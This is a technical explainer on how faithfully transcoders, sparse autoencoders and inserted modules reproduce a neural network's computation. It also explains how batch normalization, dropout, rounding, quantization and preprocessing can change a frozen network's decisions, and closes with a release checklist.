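A transcoder has the same form, but it reads a layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y instead of copying the activation it reads. Training minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction. In language models, the layer is usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's position separately. MLPs alternate with attention layers, which carry information between tokens. A transcoder can also run beside the MLP or replace it.

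### Replacing every MLP in a language model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of a language model at once. The team, at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features contribute to the output of their own layer and of every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the number of the layer, and JumpReLU passes on values above a threshold and turns the rest into zeros. The loss is the sum of the squared errors at all layers plus a penalty,

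λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ),

where dᵢ combines everything that feature i adds to the various layers, and λ and c are settings. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty works roughly like a count of the active features.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's top choice for the next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

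The researchers chose these prompts to be hard. The original model completed all of them correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. Every disagreement with it was therefore an error, and the test excluded the easy tokens that almost any model gets right.

Easy tokens can make a large difference to agreement rates. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tested transcoders that make a base language model imitate a reasoning model. According to the paper, the base model agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens without transcoders, 86.4% with the sparsest transcoders and 90.8% with denser ones. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of the tokens tested. The prompts differed from Anthropic's, so these figures don't show that the smaller model's transcoders were twice as good.

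Ameisen and colleagues note that errors can compound across layers. Their transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations distorted by earlier replacements. The research model has 17 MLPs. As a rough illustration, if replacing each one independently left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, the chance that it stayed the same through all 17 replacements would be 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%.

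Inserting even one module can noticeably worsen a network's predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites an experiment that put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into a single layer of GPT-4. The modified model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute.

Some uses tolerate such errors better than others. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders and ran the original and modified models on 512 prompts. The paper describes the images as qualitatively the same, though not identical. Such differences may be acceptable in a picture, but similar errors could change a classifier's decision when its top two logits are nearly tied.

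### Adding the error back

To study how the original model responds to one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the numbers by which its normalization layers rescale the activations.
2. Keep these values fixed in the replacement model.
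3. At each layer, calculate the transcoder's error, y − ŷ, and add it to the transcoder's output as a constant.

Since ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, every layer, and therefore the whole model, now produces exactly its original output. In the toy network, the error is (0.8, −0.6). Adding it to (1.2, 1.6) restores the embedding (2, 1), and the head predicts A again.

The match is guaranteed only for that prompt. Suppose a change to the input switches off the weaker feature, so that the embedding becomes (1.2, 1.6). The original network now chooses B. The autoencoder still outputs (1.2, 1.6), which now equals the embedding, but the local model adds the error from the original prompt, gets (2, 1) and chooses A. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

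They measured this divergence by making corresponding changes to the activations of both models and comparing the effects on later layers. One layer further on, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers. The direction of the effects became less accurate gradually, but their size could be very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that holding the normalization fixed caused the errors in size. They also held the attention patterns fixed in both models, so the test leaves out differences caused by changes in attention.

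The local model is more useful for predicting which features influence others. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model one at a time and recorded the effect on later features. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between these effects and the local model's predictions was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted order was entirely correct.

Individual experiments were also mostly consistent with the predictions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features track the last digits and others the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the features for 9 should then have produced 92, as if it had added 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

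The error terms remain unexplained. In one case, someone scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Almost everything in the researchers' diagram for the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Fixing the attention patterns hides other causes. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the diagram showed that the model answered "B" because of features on the token after option B, but not how it had recognized 1945 as the correct year.

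### The right output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can also be wrong about the mechanism when its error is zero, as in the absolute-value experiment by Olah. The original network there uses two ReLU units for each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

For xᵢ = −0.5, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. Each output depends only on its own input. On ordinary random data, a transcoder learned almost exactly these units.

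Olah then repeated the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) in the training data. For p, the original network needs three active units, one for each 1. The transcoder's special feature does the same job alone:

y = p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b).

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, this feature's strength on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs exactly p. The output is correct, and the sparsity penalty is lower because one feature is active instead of three.

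When the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the original network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). If only the special feature is active, its strength falls to 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, and the transcoder's outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The second and third outputs therefore depend on the first input in the transcoder, but not in the original network. Adding the error back at p would not fix this, because there is no error at p.

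The general tool for detecting this is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three inputs at p, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the special feature's Jacobian consists entirely of ones. When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's training, the special feature disappeared, although some other features were still slightly off. Comparing full Jacobians would take a great deal of computation in a large model, but comparing their effects on random directions gives an estimate with much less.

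Olah also sees reason for some optimism, because a transcoder has to reproduce the original's activations after every layer. This leaves it less room to use a different mechanism than if it only had to match the final output. Likewise, two sorting algorithms are probably the same if their memory matches after every step.

The cross-layer design weakens this safeguard because one feature can write to many layers. On a prompt about countries and capitals, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes the explanation easier to read, but acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model computes the result in several steps.

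Transcoders for real language models also differ from the original MLPs in their Jacobians. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found an alignment of only about 0.3 for a layer of Gemma 3 4B, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that alignment came from features that had copied a single neuron of the original MLP. The other features alone reached about 0.05.

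Many of those other features also depended on the transcoder's random starting weights. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second transcoder trained from different starting weights. The unmatched features may still be useful descriptions. Transcoders had features for many two-word phrases that no single neuron represented. But a feature that disappears when somebody repeats the training is weak evidence of how the original network works.

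Bushnaq and colleagues avoid imitation by splitting each weight matrix of a small language model into simple pieces and a remainder that add up to the original matrix. This is much like an exact split of a linear head. With every piece and the remainder in place, the model computes the same function as before. But an explanation uses only the pieces that matter for a given token, on average 205 out of about 10,000. Running the model with only those pieces raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

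The other pieces are supposed to be irrelevant for that token, so it shouldn't matter which of them are switched on. To test this, the researchers searched for the most harmful combination. The KL divergence from the original network was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but the result means that the "irrelevant" pieces are harmless only in some combinations.

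### Local accuracy, average behavior and specific tasks

How closely an inserted module reproduces the activation may not show how much it affects the network's output, because the later layers could be very sensitive to some errors and insensitive to others. Deshpande tried to control which errors a sparse autoencoder makes by training it both to reconstruct the activation and to preserve the information that linear predictors can extract from it. A linear predictor trained on the reconstructions should then give similar answers to one trained on the original activations.

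This goal doesn't guarantee that a frozen network can use the reconstruction. Swapping the two numbers in the toy embedding, from (2, 1) to (1, 2), loses no information, and a newly trained head could swap its weights to match. But the frozen head would compute 2.0 for A and 2.5 for B, and choose B.

Deshpande therefore inserted three pairs of autoencoders, each with one ordinary and one modified version, after the eighth block (an attention layer and an MLP) of GPT-2 small. The first test measured the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions on 2,048 stretches of web text. The modified version would pass if its divergence was at most 1% higher than the ordinary version's. In all three pairs, it was 1–3% lower.

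The second test used 2,048 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". The modified version was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, a net loss of 18 to 49 correct answers. A user who had seen only the web-text result would have expected the modified version to be at least as good.

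Both tests compare one inserted module with another, so they don't show how many of GPT-2's own decisions survive.

Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, tested directly whether local accuracy predicts performance. They removed two consecutive blocks from the frozen model Qwen3-1.7B and put a simple trained function in their place:

g(h) = h + Wh + b.

This function is meant to save computation rather than explain anything, but it raises the same question as a transcoder. One version was trained to match the output of the missing blocks. The other was trained to make the whole model predict the next token well, with the error signal passing back through the frozen layers. Nine comparisons covered three places in the network, each with three orderings of the training data.

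On new text from Wikipedia, the source of the training data, the second version predicted better in all nine comparisons. Its loss was 0.19 nats lower on average, equivalent to giving the correct token about 21% more probability. But it reproduced the missing blocks less accurately, and its predictions were less like the original model's. In two of the three places, models trained this way predicted Wikipedia text better than the complete original model did.

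On LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels, the ranking reversed in all nine comparisons. The version trained on next-token prediction was worse by 0.07 to 0.20 nats, depending on its position in the network. It was even worse than deleting the two blocks without replacing them. It had apparently adapted to Wikipedia in a way that made it worse on other text.

This result doesn't make local matching the safe choice in general. A third version, which matched the blocks' output using a standard least-squares calculation, predicted better than the first on both kinds of text, so the training procedure mattered as well as the goal. The experiment also tested only one kind of replacement, with short training runs. Similar tests on GPT-2 showed the same reversal between Wikipedia and LAMBADA in all five places tested, this time against the least-squares version.

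Shabalin and Piotrowski found another mismatch between local accuracy and behavior. They kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and corrected the result with a single trained matrix. This reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's final predictions closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting behavior. However, the comparison probably favors the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on KL, while transcoders are usually trained only on reconstruction.

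### Layers placed in front of the network

An added module can also come before the first frozen layer. Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, work with networks that take tables of numbers as input, such as the activity of thousands of genes. Their layer multiplies each input by a weight of its own before the frozen network receives it:

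x′ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ) × xᵢ.

All the weights start at 1, so at first the layer has no effect. Training then adjusts only these weights, with a penalty that pushes them toward zero. After training, a large weight is supposed to mean that an input is important, and a weight of zero that it is irrelevant.

Suwa and colleagues call this process non-invasive because it doesn't change the network's architecture or parameters, but it can still change the network's decisions. For example, if the toy head is the frozen network and its two features are the inputs, the weights (0.4, 1) turn (2, 1) into (0.8, 1). The logits become 1.3 for A and 1.4 for B, so the network chooses B.

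Removing the layer after the analysis restores the original decisions, as the paper points out. But the researchers also suggest keeping it for later predictions, and report that it typically improves them. They tested it on emails, which the network had to classify as spam or not, and on gene data from liver and breast tissue. They give average scores such as accuracy, but not how often the network made the same decision with and without the layer. The last column shows the range that is compatible with the accuracies, assuming both versions faced the same test cases:

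| Dataset | Accuracy without the layer | Accuracy with the layer | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 97.6% | 97.3% | 0.3–5.1% |
| Liver | 80.0% | 82.7% | 2.7–37.3% |
| Breast | 94.5% | 97.0% | 2.5–8.5% |

The gains on the gene data are uncertain. The liver dataset has only 48 samples, and accuracy varied by about seven percentage points between test runs.

The layer had mixed results as an explanation. In an artificial dataset where 30 of the 100 inputs were informative, 90.6% of the 30 inputs it ranked highest were informative, compared with 96–99% for several standard methods. In another test, the researchers removed the layer, set its highest-ranked inputs to zero and ran the original network. Accuracy fell significantly, which is good evidence that the original network relies on those inputs.

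A weight of zero is weaker evidence that an input is irrelevant. If two genes always rise and fall together, training may set one weight to zero and increase the other, even though the original network uses both. The weights are also the same for every sample, so they can't explain why the network classified one patient's differently from another's.

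## How a network with frozen weights can still change its outputs

Comparing a wrapped model with its original makes sense only if the original stays the same. A network's outputs depend on its weights, but also on stored statistics, the mode it runs in, and how the machine rounds numbers. A change in any of these other factors can alter a decision, even if the added component is read-only.

### Batch normalization

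Many image networks, including ResNets, contain batch normalization layers. These rescale each feature so that its values have an average near 0 and a spread near 1:

output = γ × (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β.

Here m and v are the feature's mean and variance, γ and β are trained weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, the layer calculates m and v from the current batch, the group of inputs that the network is processing together. It also keeps running averages of both, which it uses in inference mode. In PyTorch, every batch in training mode changes the stored mean to

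(1 − r) × stored mean + r × batch mean,

where the update rate r is 0.1 by default, according to PyTorch's documentation.

Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 0.5, and an engineer trains a concept head on images from a new camera, for which the feature's mean is 2.5. For simplicity, let the variance stay at 1, with γ = 1 and β = 0. After n batches, the stored mean is 2.5 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.7 after one batch and about 1.80 after ten. The original network normalized an input of 1.0 to 0.5, but after ten batches the same input is normalized to about −0.80. If a ReLU comes next, as it often does, its output drops from 0.5 to 0, so later layers no longer receive the feature for that input.

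These changes can happen even with gradients switched off. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* recommends freezing part of a network with requires_grad_(False), but this acts on parameters, and the stored averages are not parameters. In PyTorch's source code, a layer that tracks these averages updates them whenever it is in training mode, even if no gradients are needed. Turning on inference_mode doesn't prevent this either. The documentation page PyTorch's *inference_mode* warns that model.eval() is also needed to make batch normalization use its stored averages. Calling eval() once isn't always enough, because many training loops call train() on the whole wrapped model, which puts the frozen encoder back into training mode.

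Training mode also gives the new component the wrong embeddings to learn from. If the batch mean is 2.5, the input of 1.0 becomes −1.5 during training but −0.80 when the finished model runs. In the network that passed the original tests, it became 0.5.

Keras handles this more safely. Freezing a batch normalization layer also puts it into inference mode, so its averages stay fixed, according to the Keras documentation page *BatchNormalization layer*. If the engineer freezes the layer after calling compile(), the change has no effect until compile() is called again. Old code may also behave differently, because frozen layers kept updating their statistics before version 2.1.3, according to the Datumbox blog post *The Batch Normalization layer of Keras is broken*. Keras's default momentum of 0.99 is the weight on the old average, so its update rate is 0.01. An unfrozen Keras layer would take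 about 105 batches to drift as far as the PyTorch layer does in ten.

The drift is easy to miss because the wrapped model and the "original" often share one encoder in memory. If a probe's training loop has shifted the averages, both models use the shifted ones and their outputs match on every input. Detecting the change requires comparing against outputs saved before the training began.

Most transformers use other kinds of normalization, which depend only on the current input and store no averages, so this problem mainly affects image networks.

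### Dropout

Dropout layers also behave differently in the two modes. In training mode, a dropout layer sets each value to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). In inference mode, it passes all values through unchanged, as PyTorch's *Dropout* explains. Keras's special rule for batch normalization doesn't apply to dropout, so a frozen dropout layer can remain active while the new component trains.

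If the toy network had a dropout layer with p = 0.5 between its encoder and its head, the embedding (2, 1) would turn into one of four embeddings with equal probability:

| After dropout | Logit for A | Logit for B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 5 | 4 | A |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | A |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | B |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The logits average 2.5 and 2.0, as in the original network, but the model chooses B at least a quarter of the time. Unlike drifting averages, dropout doesn't change the network's stored numbers, so switching to evaluation mode restores the original decisions.

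### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Just above 1, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half that gap. Adding them together first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32, the 32-bit full-precision format, both orders give the same result.

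Rounding can also turn a small difference between the top two logits into a tie. Between 2 and 4, bf16 numbers are 1/64 apart, so logits of 2.500 and 2.506 both become 2.5, and the decision depends on how the software breaks ties.

A network computes each of its values by adding up many products, often thousands. The software divides these sums among a chip's cores, and the fastest way to divide them depends on the batch size, which changes with the number of other requests that arrive at the same time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this variation as the main reason hosted language models answer the same prompt differently even when they always choose the most probable token. Repeating a single matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results every time, which contradicts a common earlier explanation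 that the differences arise because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

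Hardware and batch size can also change a frozen network's outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran language models in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. Across the 12 setups, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in bf16 was about 1 point.

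Long answers are especially sensitive, because one changed token affects all the later ones. A classifier decides in a single pass, so its output has less chance to diverge. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and ran them under different settings. Changing only the batch size in full precision flipped none of 226,104 decisions and moved probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. In bf16, one prediction's probability moved by 56.7 percentage points, but decisions changed mostly where the top two options were close.

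Language models that write text before making a decision are more exposed to such changes. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) describes a test in which eight senders submitted the same prompts to a server at once, five times each. The label varied on 5 of 70 prompts for one model, 4 of 57 for another and 12 of 70 for a third. Batch-invariant kernels removed all the differences for the first two models, but the third couldn't run with them. For the first model, they increased the running time from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster alternative that keeps ordinary kernels but controls the sizes of the calculations they perform. It processed 15–324% more text in the same time than batch-invariant methods did.

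### Restarts, compilation and changes of software

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured several sources of change on the same 2,400 decisions. They used two models that choose from fixed sets of options, Clef-flash and the larger Clef. The table shows how many decisions changed. The last two rows are for quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits:

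| What changed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the serving program llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting the serving program vLLM | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Switching to a different serving program | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

The kernel can change by accident. The software library that ran the original models selects a kernel based on which other packages are installed, and the version used in the test didn't report which one it selected. Installing an interpretability tool could therefore change some decisions, even before anyone attaches the tool to the network, if it also installs a package that affects this selection.

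Compilation, which translates a model into optimized code for a particular chip, can have a similar effect. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a bug report in which the compiler timed several ways of performing an operation when the server first started, then kept the fastest. Different servers could therefore add numbers in different orders. In their tests with the 4-bit Clef, the first server compiled its code, while the second and third loaded compiled code from storage. The first differed from each of the others on 22 decisions, but those two differed from each other on only four. Compilation may explain this, but the first server had also processed a longer series of requests.

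### Reduced precision

Quantization rounds the weights, so the deployed network computes a slightly different function even without further training. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five public models with four common deployment tools. All 34 conversions in strict full precision, each tested on either 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences, reproduced every decision of the original models.

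The 8-bit conversions changed some decisions. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 gave a different answer from the original on 4.07% of images, although its accuracy was only 0.15 percentage points lower. It misclassified 114 images that the original had classified correctly, corrected 102 of the original's errors, and replaced one wrong answer with another on about 100 images. In a typical example from another 8-bit version, the original classified a dog as a golden retriever with 14% probability, against 12% for cocker spaniel, and the converted network chose cocker spaniel.

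Dutta and colleagues found the same cancellation in compressed language models, and it can be nearly complete. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that 1,000 decisions differed between Clef and its 4-bit version over a full set of 31,275 questions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another, so the 4-bit version answered only six fewer questions correctly than the original.

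Repeating a network's conversion to 8-bit can change its decisions. The conversion tools use a small set of sample inputs to choose how to round, and two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 made with different samples of 256 images disagreed on 3.44% of decisions. A component that worked with one version therefore needs retesting with the next.

Some settings reduce precision without an obvious warning. TF32, a format on recent Nvidia GPUs, uses only the first 10 of the 23 bits that hold an FP32 number's digits. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), TF32 is on by default for convolutions, the main operation in many image networks. Rane found that TF32 changed nine of 7,854 decisions for one network in a tool other than PyTorch that also allows TF32 by default.

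With some kinds of quantization, a decision can depend on other people's inputs in the same batch. If the software sets its rounding scale from the largest values in the batch, an unusual input can change how coarsely the software rounds all the others. Kasa and colleagues found that changing only the other texts in a batch of 256 flipped about 3.7% of decisions for the most sensitive type of classifier. Fixing the scale in advance removed the effect.

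### Components that no longer match the network

A component can also stop working properly if someone changes the network it was made for. Suppose developers retrain the toy network, and the two features swap places. The usual input now gives the embedding (1, 2) instead of (2, 1). The weights in the new head have swapped as well, so the logits are still 2.5 for A and 2.0 for B, and every decision stays the same.

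But the "crest" probe from earlier, sigmoid(4z₁ − 4), still reads the first feature, so its probability for a crest falls from 98% to 50% on the same picture. If the team instead keeps the old head and updates only the encoder, the logits become 2.0 for A and 2.5 for B, so the decision changes. A replacement head that the team trained on the old encoder would also be outdated. Comparing decisions would catch the outdated head but not the outdated probe, because nothing in the network uses the probe's output.

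Different preprocessing can cause a mismatch even when the versions are the same. The program that makes the decisions and the one that explains them may use separate code to resize images or prepare text. For example, texts in a batch must have the same length, so software pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. Kasa and colleagues put this padding on the left in classifiers based on GPT-2, which has a separate learned vector for each position. More padding moved every real word to a later position, which changed the network's input. Changing the amount of padding flipped about one in five of these classifiers' decisions, compared with none for classifiers that put the padding on the right.

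Unlike rounding errors, padding also changed decisions that the classifiers had made with high confidence. Numbering only the real words solved the problem, but the developers had to do this during training too, because accuracy fell when the researchers changed the numbering only afterwards.

Even with identical preprocessing, an explanation from a separate run may describe a different decision. For example, a hospital's server might classify scans in large batches in bf16, while a second program later explains them one at a time in full precision. Thinking Machines ran the same language model in two programs, one to write text and the other to train on it, and found that the KL divergence between their predictions was typically around 0.001, with occasional spikes. A divergence of only 0.0008 is enough to turn a 51–49 split into 49–51.

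If the two runs disagree, a clinician might read an explanation for "benign" beside a decision of "malignant". It is safer to explain activations saved during the run that makes the decision. If saving them takes too much storage, the second program can at least record its own decision and flag any disagreement.

### A release check

These problems need different tests, and the order matters because each step makes the next one easier to interpret:

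1. Hash the weights and stored statistics. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. Take one before training the component and another afterwards. Include the batch normalization averages and, in PyTorch, the counter that PyTorch increases whenever such a layer updates its averages. If the counter has gone up, the layer has run in training mode. Store the encoder's hash with the component, so that the software can refuse to combine it with a different version. The preprocessing code needs a hash too.

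2. Force inference mode. In PyTorch, call eval() on the whole wrapped model after the last call to train(), then check the setting of every layer. Running the same input several times in the same way is a useful extra test, because active dropout will usually change the logits.

3. Compare logits on fixed inputs before and after attachment. Save the original network's logits before attaching anything, then use the same machine, batch size and number format for the second run. A read-only component should leave every logit identical, unless recompiling has changed the order of the sums. An exact rewrite should change them only by rounding errors. For a replacement head or an inserted module, count the changed decisions, then apply the margin test and the sampling bound.

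4. Repeat the comparison on the serving system. Use the real number format and realistic traffic, record which kernels run, and restart the server more than once. The component itself may change how the server works, for example by taking up memory and forcing it to use smaller batches.

The choice of inputs matters in the last two steps. Rane selected the 200 training images on which the original network's top two probabilities were closest. All 40 converted image networks that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test also changed at least one decision on these images. The 27 that had preserved every decision changed none. A random set of 200 images detected 95% of the 40 but gave a weaker signal; one 8-bit ResNet-50 changed 51 decisions on the selected images and 10 on the random ones.

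Close decisions are a good test for rounding errors. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found that at least 89% of the flipped decisions in quantized reward models, which score the answers of other models, occurred where the original score gap was less than twice the typical quantization error. A preprocessing mistake can also change confident decisions, so the fixed inputs should include ordinary cases and, for text, a range of lengths.

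*Detent* (2026) tests the effect of traffic with 26 cases that run a request in one batch and then again in the same batch or a different one. Some cases change the other requests in the batch, while others move the request within the batch or change how much earlier work the server reuses.

The team should run the original network through the same tests without the component. If two restarts of the original differ on 22 of 2,400 decisions, then 20 differences between the original and the network with the component are not enough to show that the component caused them.
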